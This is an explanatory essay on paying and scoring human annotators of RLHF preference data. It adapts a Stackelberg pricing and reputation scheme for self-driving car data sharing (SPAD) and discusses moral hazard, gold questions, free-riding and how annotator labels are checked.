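# Leader-follower payment contracts and reputation scores for the people who label preference data

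## How preference labels are bought and used

A preference label is a person's report of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, buy these labels in bulk and use them to train their models to give the kind of answer people choose. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The results depend on the people who choose, and a label clicked at random looks exactly like a careful one, so the buyer has to decide what to pay, what to check and whom to keep hiring.

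### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets, and the model drafts two answers. Answer A explains in four paragraphs that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some of the tablets less effective. Answer B tells the user in two sentences to speak to a pharmacist before taking it. An annotator, a person paid to label data, picks the answer they prefer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the result as (x, y₁, y₂, Z), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and Z is 1 if the annotator prefers the first answer and 0 if they prefer the second.

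The company collects a large number of such records and fits a reward model to them. This is a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. A common way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator picks A. If the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5, then exp(1.5) is 4.48 and exp(0.5) is 1.65, so the predicted probability is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 73%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

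Fitting the model adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. A label for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model had given to B, and a label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. These adjustments cancel out when 73 of every 100 labels favour A, so with enough labels the gap reflects the share of annotators who choose each response. The unexpected label therefore moves the scores nearly three times as far as the expected one, whether the annotator had a good reason for it or was rushing.

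The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes collecting human comparisons as a critical bottleneck in this process. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labelled pairs, which is called direct preference optimization, but they need the same labels. Either way, a label affects answers well beyond its own pair. For example, an annotator who always favours the short answer about ibuprofen may also make the chatbot's answers about tax shorter.

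### The requester, the vendor and the annotator

The requester is the company that buys the labels and sets the terms of payment. It often works through a vendor, a firm that recruits annotators, assigns the work and reviews the results. One of the largest vendors is Mercor, in San Francisco. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced a funding round that valued the company at $20 billion and put its network at more than five million experts. Far fewer work on any given day. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports 30,000 contractors, who together receive more than $4 million a day, or roughly $133 each.

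The arrangement can leave the annotator knowing very little about the buyer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI systems, follows a former content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. Mercor had her sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Her managers called the buyer only "the client". Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Her next assignment, assessing conversations between a chatbot and its users, came on a Sunday evening with 45 minutes' notice.

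Most advertisements quote an hourly rate. On 5 December 2026 the median of 3,262 advertised rates was $50, with a typical range of $35 to $150, according to the job board AITraining.jobs (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). Specialists can get more. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, found platforms recruiting professionals at $100 an hour and up, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports an offer of $400 for civil rights attorneys. Rates also vary widely within a single field. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $300 an hour at the vendor Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. These are all advertised rates, and a good hourly rate doesn't guarantee hours of work, as Katya found.

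The cost of a label depends on how long the comparison takes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds on average to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query. That comes to $5.82 a label at $50 an hour, or about $47 at $400 an hour. The requester also pays the vendor's cut. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting on the company's finances. On that split, the $5.82 label costs the requester about $8.70, and a million of them cost about $8.7 million. Easier pairs would cost much less.

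Annotators may be paid by the hour or per task, with a fixed sum for each finished pair, and they may also earn a bonus for passing a quality test. Skimming makes an hourly annotator's work easier but doesn't raise their pay. An annotator paid $5.82 a pair who skims each one in 100 seconds makes about $210 an hour instead of $50. A bonus is meant to discourage skimming, and how well it does so depends on the test.

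### How much human judgement the laboratories still buy

People still rate chatbot answers for the largest AI laboratories. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, described hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. According to an internal document he obtained, OpenAI may have more than ten thousand contractors across its various projects.

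The vendors' revenues have grown quickly. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models, according to financial documents cited in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. The Information reported separately that Handshake, a job site for graduates that moved into AI training, had reached nearly $1 billion in annualized revenue from that business, up from $550 million in January. Surge AI, which focuses on RLHF, had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Surge AI*. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiting firm's blog post, repeats an estimate from Time magazine that each major laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on human-generated data.

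These sums cover every kind of human data, so they are an upper limit, and probably a high one, on what laboratories spend on preference labels. Much of the newer work does not involve preference labels. According to 凤凰网's feature, chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable, while programming models improved faster because a computer can check whether code runs. Laboratories responded by paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. Katya did this in her first project, writing questions, ideal answers and the list of standards that made them ideal.

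In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model ranks the answers instead of a person. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that early studies found this about as good as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, and much cheaper. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares human and AI labels on a simpler job, spotting hate speech in TikTok comments. Human labels cost 8.3 cents each, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Researchers who need a lot of preference data now often start from a model's judgements. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) does this, with the stated aim of cutting annotation costs without fully replacing human preference judgements.

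A laboratory that pays a lawyer $400 an hour presumably wants something that a model cannot yet supply for a tenth of a cent, but it may receive a label made by a model anyway. Contractors told Cox that colleagues use AI to do the work "all the time" and lose their positions for it. Mercor's contracts forbid the practice, and the company says it removes anyone it catches.

### Prices, responses and hidden effort

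Economists model this kind of purchase as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and followers respond after seeing it. For example, a requester might value a careful label at $10, while careful reading costs the annotator $5 in time and concentration. The requester leads by offering either $4 or $6 per careful label. The annotator would lose $1 per label at $4 and so declines, and the requester gains nothing. At $6, the annotator accepts and gains $1, while the requester gains $4. The requester's advantage as leader is that it can predict these responses before committing to a price, so it offers $6.

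The example assumes that the requester can tell a careful label from a careless one. If it cannot, and pays $6 for any label, the annotator nets $1 by reading carefully and $6 by flipping a coin. Raising the price does not help, because the $5 difference remains. At $20, the annotator nets $15 by reading carefully and $20 by flipping a coin.

The requester cannot observe an annotator's effort and so cannot pay for it directly, a problem economists usually call moral hazard. Following the model in Liu and colleagues, effort here means the share of pairs, written η (eta), that an annotator judges with care. The rest get random labels. If an annotator with η = 0.6 labels 100 pairs, 60 labels reflect a real judgement and 40 are random. About 20 of the random labels will happen to match what careful reading would have produced, so about 80 labels come out as they should, and nothing in the file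 marks the other 20. Software like that on Katya's computer might show that an annotator was at the keyboard, but it could hardly show that they weighed the two answers. One contractor who has worked for several AI companies told Cox of sometimes giving the work "zero attention" and choosing at random.

Engineers faced a version of this problem before RLHF existed. *Incentive Mechanisms for Participatory Sensing* (Restuccia, Das and Payton, 2015) surveys ways to reward smartphone owners for sending in sensor readings such as traffic or air quality, and includes Stackelberg games among the standard approaches. According to the survey, most existing mechanisms rewarded users regardless of the quality of their reports, which invites abuse. The survey also distinguishes incentive mechanisms, which reward people for contributing, from reputation systems, which use people's past behaviour to predict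 whether their data is reliable and filter out the rest. A sensor reading can be compared with the actual traffic, but it is less obvious what to compare a preference label with.

### What counts as a wrong label

Suppose one careful annotator prefers a long answer about ibuprofen and another prefers a short one. Coyne, of the University of Toronto, argues that whether either has made a mistake depends on what the annotators are there to do, and that developers seldom spell this out.

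On the extension account, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every pair themselves. A label is wrong if the designers would have chosen differently, and they need no other reason to overrule it. Coyne's clearest case is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which states that "we are aligning to our preferences".

The evidence account holds that annotators know something the designers don't, and that the designers would be irrational to ignore it. Sometimes this knowledge is factual. If a pharmacist rejects answer A because it misdescribes a drug interaction, the designers have a reason to change their minds, and the label is wrong only if the pharmacist is mistaken. At other times the labels are evidence of what people in general want, and a minority label need not be an error. If 27% of the public would prefer the short answer,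 about 27% of the labels should favor it. Coyne places a 2022 Anthropic paper under the evidence account because its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

The authority account goes further and gives annotators, as a representative sample of the public, the authority to decide how the system should behave. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". Their labels are binding even if the designers disagree, as long as the labels rest on a reasonable reading of the question. To the objection that people who answer to the designers can have no authority over them, Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then abide by their decisions. That shows such an arrangement is possible, but it is quite unlike the market described above, where vendors recruit by credentials and a project can end within the week.

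The choice of account determines which checks make sense. A gold question is a pair with an agreed answer, mixed into the work to test the annotator. Coyne observes that this test presupposes extension if the agreed answer comes from the designers, as does dropping annotators for disagreeing with a company's staff. Measuring how often annotators agree with one another suits extension, or evidence about facts, but not when the aim is to record the range of public opinion or to let a representative group decide, because honest people can be expected to differ there. Coyne recommends splitting the task up and treating each part in the way that suits it. For the ibuprofen pair, that could mean asking pharmacists whether the medical claim is right and a broad sample of users which length they prefer.

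A label chosen at random is worthless under all of these accounts, so a requester has reason to pay labelers to be careful whichever account it adopts. But it is hard to detect careless labeling without also punishing labelers who honestly disagree.

The proposal comes from a scheme for sharing data between vehicles. It treats buying labels as a Stackelberg game in which the requester, as leader, announces a price and a rule that ties payment to some measure of label quality. Each annotator sees these terms and chooses how much effort to put in. The requester then uses a reputation score, computed from the annotator's record, to flag careless or false labels and to help decide whose work to accept and what to pay for it.

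## The vehicle data-sharing scheme that combines payments with reputation

*Secured and Cooperative Publish/Subscribe Scheme in Autonomous Vehicular Networks* (2023), by Wang, Su and colleagues, proposes SPAD, a scheme for self-driving cars that travel as a fleet along the same route and sell one another sensor data. For example, a car stuck behind a lorry could buy the view from the car in front of the lorry. SPAD uses a payment to discourage sellers from sending poor data, and a reputation score to identify those that send false data.

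### What the vehicles buy and sell

The scheme connects cars that offer data, called publishers, with cars that buy it, called subscribers. One car in each fleet, the master vehicle, keeps a list of the available data and matches subscribers with publishers. Each item is available as raw sensor data, such as a laser scan of the road ahead, or as a processed result, such as a list of the objects in the scan. The processed result is much smaller and saves the subscriber some computing. If the publisher's processing might be unreliable, the subscriber can buy the raw data and process it itself.

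Wang and colleagues want to stop two kinds of publisher from selling bad data. A free-riding publisher sends low-quality or meaningless data because good data costs more to produce. A malicious publisher sends false data for its own ends. It might report a traffic jam that doesn't exist so that other cars leave the road clear.

### Price times quality

The subscriber is the leader in the game and sets a price, p. The publisher sees the price and chooses a quality, q, between 0 and 1. For raw data, q is the share of the publisher's sensing capacity that it uses. For a processed result, q is the share of its computing capacity. The subscriber then pays p × q, so at a price of 2 cents, the publisher earns 1 cent for data of half quality.

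This avoids a problem with paying a flat $6 for every preference label, which is that a labeler who flips a coin earns as much as one who reads carefully. But the subscriber has to be able to measure quality. Wang and colleagues assume that the system sets the criteria for q and that every vehicle knows them. A company buying preference labels has no such measure.

Each side's payoff is what it gains minus what it gives up:

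subscriber's payoff = value of the data − payment − cost of delay

publisher's payoff = payments − cost of producing the data − energy used to send it − fee to the master vehicle

The game is easier to follow with one subscriber and one publisher. Setting SPAD's scaling constants to 1, and leaving out the delay, energy and fee because neither side's choice affects them, gives:

subscriber's payoff = αR ln(1 + q) − pq

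publisher's payoff = pq − εq²

Here α (alpha) is how much the subscriber values quality, R is the publisher's reputation score and ε (epsilon) is the publisher's cost parameter. Because of the logarithm, ln, each improvement in quality is worth a little less than the one before. The publisher's costs rise faster as quality increases, because q is squared. If ε is 1, raising quality from 0 to 0.5 costs 0.25, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 costs another 0.75.

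### Solving the game backwards

The subscriber's best price depends on how the publisher will respond to it, so the solution starts with the publisher's response. Economists call this backward induction.

A small increase in quality earns the publisher p per unit and costs it 2εq per unit. It raises quality until the two are equal, which gives:

q = p/(2ε)

With ε = 1, a price of 1 yields a quality of 0.5 and a price of 2 yields the maximum of 1, so paying more than 2 would not improve quality.

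The subscriber can now work out what each level of quality will cost. To get q it must offer p = 2εq, so it pays 2εq² in total, which is twice what the data costs the publisher to produce. Its payoff becomes:

αR ln(1 + q) − 2εq²

A small increase in quality adds αR/(1 + q) per unit to the value of the data and 4εq per unit to the bill. The best quality for the subscriber is where these are equal, so q(1 + q) = αR/(4ε). The positive solution is:

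q = (√(1 + αR/ε) − 1)/2

If this comes to more than 1, the subscriber pays for a quality of 1.

Suppose that ε = 1, α = 4 and R = 0.75. Then αR/ε is 3, the square root of 1 + 3 is 2, and q is 0.5. The subscriber gets this quality by offering a price of 1. Other prices would leave it worse off:

| Price | Quality supplied | Value to subscriber | Payment | Subscriber's payoff | Publisher's payoff |
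|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.68 | 1.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.08 | 2.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

A price of 2 gets the best possible data, but almost all of the data's value goes to the publisher. The publisher would prefer that price, but the subscriber moves first and offers 1. This offer and the publisher's response form the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the subscriber picks the price that is best for itself, given that the publisher will then choose its own best response.

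If the publisher's costs double, so that ε = 2, the price the subscriber offers rises to 1.16 and quality falls to 0.29. If a second subscriber joins instead, the publisher can send the same data to both without producing it twice, so quality rises from 0.5 to 0.82 and the price each subscriber offers falls from 1 to 0.82.

### What a low reputation does

In the subscriber's payoff, R multiplies the value of the data, much like a probability that the data is true. If true data is worth 4 ln(1 + q) and false data is worth nothing, a subscriber that sees a 75% chance of the data being true can expect three-quarters of the full value.

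If the publisher's score is 0.25 instead of 0.75, the subscriber's best price drops from 1 to about 0.41, and the publisher responds with a quality of about 0.21. The payment falls from 0.50 to 0.09, and the publisher's profit falls from 0.25 to 0.04.

R does not appear in the publisher's payoff, so at a price of 1, a publisher with a score of 0.25 would supply the same quality as one with a score of 0.75. Publishers with low scores supply lower quality only because they are offered a lower price. An honest car with an undeserved low score will therefore send worse data.

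SPAD also has an admission rule under which subscribers buy only from publishers whose scores reach a threshold. In the simulations the threshold is 0.45, so a publisher with a score of 0.25 would sell nothing. A publisher with a score of 0.45 would receive a price of 0.67 and supply data with a quality of 0.34.

These rules do little to make lying unprofitable in any single round. Since q measures the resources a car uses, a malicious car could run its sensors at full capacity, alter the result and still collect the full price. It loses income only later, if a lower score reduces its price or shuts it out. Wang and colleagues describe a rise in reputation as a reward that motivates good behaviour, but their equilibrium covers one round, so it cannot show that the later losses outweigh the immediate gain. The payoff also leaves out whatever the car gains from the lie itself, such as an empty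 road.

### How a lie gets into the score

A subscriber that doubts a processed result, or receives harmful raw data, can report the publisher to the master vehicle. The master vehicle then obtains the raw sensor data from the publisher and uses digital forensics to decide whether the publisher misbehaved. For example, if a car sells the result "no obstacle ahead" and a subscriber then sees a fallen tree, the master vehicle can check the laser scan for the tree.

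The publisher might hand over a different scan. SPAD makes this harder by having publishers attach a signed hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, to everything they publish, so a scan that doesn't match is easy to detect. The hash doesn't reveal changes the car made to the scan before publishing it. The master vehicle has to detect those itself, and Wang and colleagues refer readers to earlier work on image and video forensics for methods.

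A confirmed offence goes on the publisher's record. The reputation score combines this record with the vehicle's social role, such as police car or private car, on the assumption that some kinds of vehicle are more trustworthy than others. Recent events count more than old ones, and an extra penalty makes a score fall faster than it recovers. Vehicles also earn credit for successful reports and for time without an offence.

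Many vehicle networks have less evidence than SPAD for judging a vehicle. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026) lists one system that averages all the ratings a vehicle receives. In another, roadside equipment scores the sender of a message using the trust values of the vehicles that validate it. Both depend on what other vehicles report. SPAD also needs another vehicle to complain, but the master vehicle can then check the complaint against physical evidence.

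That check is only as reliable as the forensics. The simulations assume that malicious cars' misbehaviour ends up on their records, and they don't measure how often the master vehicle might wrongly clear a malicious car or blame an innocent one.

### What the simulations tested

Wang and colleagues simulated SPAD in Matlab, a numerical computing program, using 100 road segments in an area of San Francisco about 11 by 7 kilometres. In each round, every car published one item, and the other cars in its fleet decided at random whether to subscribe.

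The cars came in three types. Legitimate cars always sent true data, malicious cars could send false or harmful data, and speculative cars chose at random between the two behaviours. In the main test of reputation, 60% of the cars were legitimate, 20% speculative and 20% malicious. The legitimate cars' scores rose over time, while the other cars' scores fell, and the malicious cars ended with the lowest scores.

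The researchers compared SPAD with five simpler schemes, two of which test the reputation score. One has no reputation system, and the other uses a standard score based only on past behaviour, with no social roles, fading or extra penalty. SPAD delivered a higher share of true and safe data than either at every mix of cars tested, from 40% to 80% legitimate.

But SPAD had a large head start. Before any car had done anything, its legitimate cars averaged a score of 0.65, compared with 0.39 for speculative cars and 0.31 for malicious ones. The differences came from the cars' social roles, because the researchers had assigned the more trusted roles to the legitimate cars. With the paper's settings, an empty record adds about 0.23 to every car's score, so roles supplied the other 0.42 for the average legitimate car and only 0.09 for the average malicious one.

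The threshold for selling data was 0.45, so the average legitimate car qualified from the start and the average speculative or malicious car did not. Under the standard score, every car started at 0.5, so all of them qualified. SPAD was therefore almost certain to deliver safer data, because its starting scores in the simulation effectively separated the trustworthy cars from the rest. In real traffic, an honest private car with the lowest role weight would start at about 0.28, and subscribers would reject it until its score improved.

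A fairer test would assign roles without regard to honesty. Adding the roles, the fading and the extra penalty one at a time would also help, since the comparison doesn't show which of them made the difference. The standard score gives some evidence that a record of behaviour is useful by itself, because all the cars started with the same score under that scheme and the scores of honest and dishonest cars still diverged.

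The test can show whether the score identifies bad sellers, but not whether the prospect of a bad score would make anyone behave better, because the simulated cars don't respond to their scores. A malicious car stays malicious, and a speculative car keeps choosing at random however far its score falls.

### Fixed prices and learning by trial and error

In the third comparison, SPAD gave both the subscriber and the publisher higher payoffs than a fixed price of 1.2 cents did. The subscriber's gain was almost guaranteed, because a buyer that knows how the seller will respond can always do at least as well by choosing its own price as by accepting someone else's. The publisher's gain depends on how low the fixed price is. In the worked example above, the publisher's profit rises with the price, so it would prefer a fixed price of 1.5 to the price of 1 that the subscriber chooses.

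The subscriber needs to know the publisher's costs to calculate the best price, but real cars may not reveal them. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which both sides learn by trial and error. The subscriber chooses from 17 prices between 0 and 5 cents after seeing the quality it received last time. The publisher chooses from 11 levels of quality after seeing the last price. Each keeps a running estimate of how much it gains from each choice, and after each round it becomes slightly more likely to make the choice that looks best.

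The two sides first practise in similar conditions and carry over what they learned, because starting with no experience would be slow. Wang and colleagues call this hotbooting. With it, prices and quality settled after about 800 rounds, compared with about 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method that started from scratch. The 800 rounds do not appear to include the practice, so hotbooting helps most where conditions are similar enough to reuse the same practice many times.

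SPAD learned faster than ordinary Q-learning, but the final quality and payoffs were only slightly higher. Both methods did much better than the fifth scheme, in which the cars pursued only immediate rewards. Under that scheme, subscribers paid more and received lower quality.

The learning rules do not respond directly to reputation. A publisher observes only the last price, so it cannot distinguish a low offer caused by a damaged score from one made by a subscriber that is still experimenting. The tests involved no real drivers or payments. The results describe how simulated cars behave when they follow the model's payoffs, and people who sell data or labels may have other motives.

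### Vehicle schemes from 2025 and 2026

Later schemes for vehicle data use prices, penalties and reputation in different combinations. *A Reliable Vertical Federated Learning Framework for Traffic State Estimation* (2025) penalizes carelessness more directly than SPAD does. When checks catch a supplier of traffic data slacking twice in a row, its penalty rises from ρ to βρ. If ρ is $2 and β is 3, the second offence costs $6. The penalty is deducted from the supplier's payoff, so being caught matters even to a supplier that doesn't care about its reputation.

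*An Efficient and Fair Map-Data-Sharing Mechanism for Vehicular Networks* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reputation threshold but replaces the buyer's price with a reverse auction, in which sellers compete to offer the lowest price. A map company announces its budget and the minimum reputation it will accept. Each vehicle then states its cost per unit of data and the most it can supply. New vehicles receive a starting score so they can take part before they have a record. The penalty for bad data depends on how many times in a row a vehicle supplies it, which is meant to keep one honest mistake from ruining the vehicle's reputation.

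In simulations by Fan and colleagues, a strict minimum score left the company with less data at a higher price per unit. With 50 vehicles and a budget of 2,000, a minimum of 0.5 brought in about 1,102 units of data. Raising it to 0.7 reduced this only to 998, but at 0.9 the company got 401 units and left more than half its budget unspent. It also paid about 2.15 per unit, compared with 1.81 at 0.5. Fan and colleagues did not measure how much more accurate the remaining data was, so the simulations don't show what the company gains by being more selective.

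In *Reputation-Based Sensing Data Collection in Vehicular Crowdsensing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a platform bargains with vehicles one at a time, in an order based on reputation, so a low score does not necessarily exclude a vehicle. The platform then plays a Stackelberg game with the customers who buy the data. The researchers tested this arrangement on real-world datasets.

*Game-Theoretic Framework for Private Data Sharing in Vehicular Networks* (AlSaqabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is more concerned with getting vehicles to take part. In its model, the buyer sets the pay, how often each vehicle sends its location, and how many servers share the incoming data. Using more servers protects privacy because each one sees less of a vehicle's route. Owners decide only whether to join, and they join if the pay outweighs their loss of privacy. The researchers estimated that loss from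 Beijing taxi routes and then simulated the decisions of 100 vehicles. Higher pay brought in more vehicles, but with diminishing returns. The scheme has no reputation score, and the buyer does not need to discourage carelessness because vehicles cannot choose to send worse data.

*Coverage-Aware Routing with Approximate Equilibrium Guarantees for Location-Diversity Vehicular Crowdsensing* (2026) describes a scheme that pays vehicles to make detours to roads where the buyer has little data. A detour is easier to verify than how carefully someone works. An incentive game determines how far each vehicle should go out of its way, and a separate routing program picks the roads.

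Sellers may also reduce data quality to protect their customers and business secrets. Wang, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Fostering Data Collaboration in Digital Transportation Marketplaces*, study a city that wants data from ride-hailing firms and other transport companies to manage its traffic. The city leads by stating how accurate the data must be. The companies can then add random noise to protect sensitive information, or refuse to share anything. They receive no payment, but better-managed traffic benefits them too. If the city demands nearly perfect data, it may get none. In the numerical studies, lower demands for accuracy made companies more willing to share, which benefited both sides.

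## Where the comparison with free-riding vehicles holds and where it fails

Wang and colleagues use the term "free riders" for cars that sell poor data. Free-riding usually means enjoying a shared good without contributing to it, which is not what a careless annotator does. This matters for the design because some of the best remedies for free-riding have no effect on someone who works for a wage.

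### A fleet that shares its data

Suppose six vehicles share a route, and anything one of them uploads is available to all six. Uploading a good scan costs a vehicle 3 and is worth 1 to each of the six, including the vehicle that made it. Each scan therefore creates 6 in value at a cost of 3, and the fleet is better off with it. The choice looks different to a single vehicle:

| What the other five do | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from holding back |
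|---|---|---|
| All five contribute | 3 | 5 |
| Two contribute | 0 | 2 |
| None contributes | −2 | 0 |

Holding back is better by 2 in every row, because the vehicle saves 3 and loses only the 1 it would have gained from its own scan. If all six reason this way, each gets 0, whereas each would have had 3 if all had contributed.

Cullity's *The Free Rider Problem* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025) lists three conditions that produce the temptation to free-ride. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member gives up more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. The fleet meets all three conditions if the vehicles decide independently.

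Companies that build self-driving cars could end up in the same position. In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) imagine a law requiring these companies to share their driving data. In one of their examples, a model trained on m data points has an accuracy of roughly a − 2√(k/m), where a is the best accuracy anyone could reach and k is the difficulty of the task. Suppose a = 0.95, k = 1, and each data point costs a millionth of what perfect accuracy would be worth to the company. A company working alone would then stop at 10,000 points, with 93% accuracy, because another point would add less value than it costs.

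Ten such companies working separately would collect 100,000 points in total. If the law gives each of them the whole pool, however, the pool stops growing at 10,000, because the value of another point depends on how large the pool already is, regardless of who collected it. The companies would collect a tenth as much data in total, and each company's model would be no better than one it could have trained alone.

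Karimireddy and colleagues propose giving each company a model whose accuracy depends on how much data the company supplied, but which is never worse than one it could have trained alone. A company that withholds data gets a less accurate model, so it has a reason to contribute even though nobody pays it.

### What a careless annotator gains

Annotators never receive the reward model, so a poorer one is no threat to them. Liu and colleagues model an annotator's payoff as the value of their pay minus the cost of their effort, without a term for the reward model's quality. Some annotators presumably use the finished chatbot, but one person's labels will hardly change the answers they get. Annotators are tempted instead by the chance to take the wage without doing the work.

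A vehicle can free-ride only when there are others on the road, but an annotator who is alone on a project can still click at random and collect $6 a label. The vehicles also bear the loss themselves when all six hold back, whereas when all the annotators on a project skim, the requester pays for worthless labels.

The equations in SPAD fit the annotator's position surprisingly well. A publisher's payoff includes nothing for the data it gets from other cars, even though the same car can both buy and sell. Wang and colleagues also expect free-riding when the pay does not cover the cost of good content, so the free-rider in their model is an underpaid supplier who skimps on quality.

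The pricing logic therefore applies to annotators better than the vocabulary does. Effort, η, replaces the vehicle's quality, q. If the requester pays p × η per label and care costs the annotator εη², the annotator chooses η = p/(2ε), just as a vehicle would. With ε at $5, the annotator takes care on half the pairs at a price of $5 and on all of them at $10.

### Quality, evidence and disputes

To pay p × η, the requester needs a measure of effort, which it doesn't have. A single laser scan can be of half quality, but a single preference label is only a choice between two answers and doesn't show how much effort went into it. The requester can only estimate effort across a batch of labels, using checks such as gold questions. It has to base pay on a sample of these checks, and it will sometimes reward the wrong person because a careful annotator can fail some checks and a careless one can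 pass some by luck.

A measure can also stop responding to effort, even when every item has a correct answer. Some requesters have an AI model label the data first and then pay people to correct it. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, careful reading catches every error, and reading costs the annotator $5 an item. An annotator who approves everything unread still gets 90% accuracy. A requester that pays for each correct label must offer $50 per label to make reading worthwhile, because reading improves the result on only one item in ten. If the AI improves to 99%, the payment must rise to $500.

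Bastani and Cachon showed in 2025 that paying for accuracy becomes more expensive as the AI gets better. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) builds on this result by proposing sentinel tasks, so that the reward for human effort doesn't depend on the AI's natural error rate. This suggests that a requester who shows annotators an AI's choice before asking for their own should pay them for catching planted errors, not for overall accuracy.

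SPAD also assumes that someone can inspect the raw data behind a suspicious result. For a preference label, that data is the prompt and the two answers. The requester already has these, but has no record of how the annotator chose between the answers. It could ask for a written reason, but an annotator can choose at random and then invent one, or have a chatbot write it. Asking annotators to highlight the passages that decided their choice would at least give the requester something to compare with the answers.

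SPAD's signed hashes would still be useful here. A hash made when the annotator clicks would show whether the vendor later changed the label, but not whether the annotator had read anything or had deliberately chosen the worse answer. The requester has to look for carelessness in patterns across many labels, which makes an offence much harder to establish than in SPAD, where one altered scan can be enough.

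The dispute between the two cars in the earlier example has a factual answer, because the fallen tree is either on the road or not. Some preference labels can also be checked against facts. A pharmacist can look up whether ibuprofen interferes with a blood-pressure tablet, and a programmer can run two pieces of code. But no fact settles whether a long answer is better than a short one.

A requester can fill the gap by making its own view the standard. According to Coyne, the InstructGPT researchers answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also used agreement with their own labels to select annotators, with 75% as a soft cut-off. This gives annotators a clear target, but it can exclude honest people. Suppose that on a certain kind of pair, the researchers always prefer the long answer and 73% of the public does. Careful annotators who are typical of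 the public would agree with the researchers 73% of the time, just below the cut-off.

Penalties should therefore depend on the kind of question. An annotator who loses pay because an answer about a drug interaction was marked wrong should be able to appeal with evidence. Disagreement on a matter of taste should not damage anyone's record unless the requester has told annotators to apply its taste instead of their own.

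### Credentials, rewards and repeat business

In SPAD, a police car starts with a better reputation than a private car. The nearest equivalent for an annotator is a professional qualification, which vendors already use in recruiting. A qualification is evidence of ability, but the requester also needs to know whether the annotator will use it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral hazard from adverse selection, which arises from hidden information about a person before the work begins. A pharmacist's licence, for example, helps with adverse selection but does not prevent the pharmacist from skimming the responses they are asked to compare.

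Experts may even have more reason to skim. If they receive a fixed sum per pair, and skimming cuts the time from 419 seconds to 100, the time saved is worth about $4.40 to someone who could earn $50 an hour elsewhere and about $35 to someone who could earn $400.

The terms of the work also affect who does it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and that the platform's contracting process may select them. Low pay per pair, for example, could drive away slow, careful readers while suiting those who skim. A requester can use credentials to decide who sees the medical questions but should give everyone the same starting score for care. Otherwise it would repeat the head start that made SPAD look so effective in simulation.

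Vehicles in a fleet also need one another's data, so a data-sharing system has a second way to reward them. It can offer better data to those that contribute well, much as Karimireddy and colleagues would offer better models. A requester has no such reward for annotators, so any incentive has to come through pay or access to future work. Annotators would value a free chatbot subscription as they would any other perk, and it would encourage care only if they could lose it by failing checks.

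Access to future work is valuable only if more work is coming. Wang and colleagues assume that a fleet stays fairly stable for a time and that each car's registration is tied to its licence number, so the car keeps its record. In the labelling market, the vendor often keeps the record, and a project can end as abruptly as Katya's did. A bad score on that project would have affected her little unless the vendor consulted it when choosing labellers for the next one.

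This suggests that the vendor should keep one record across all its projects, and that a requester with a short project should rely more on pay than on reputation. The requester could hold back part of the pay until the checks are complete, if the contract says so from the start.

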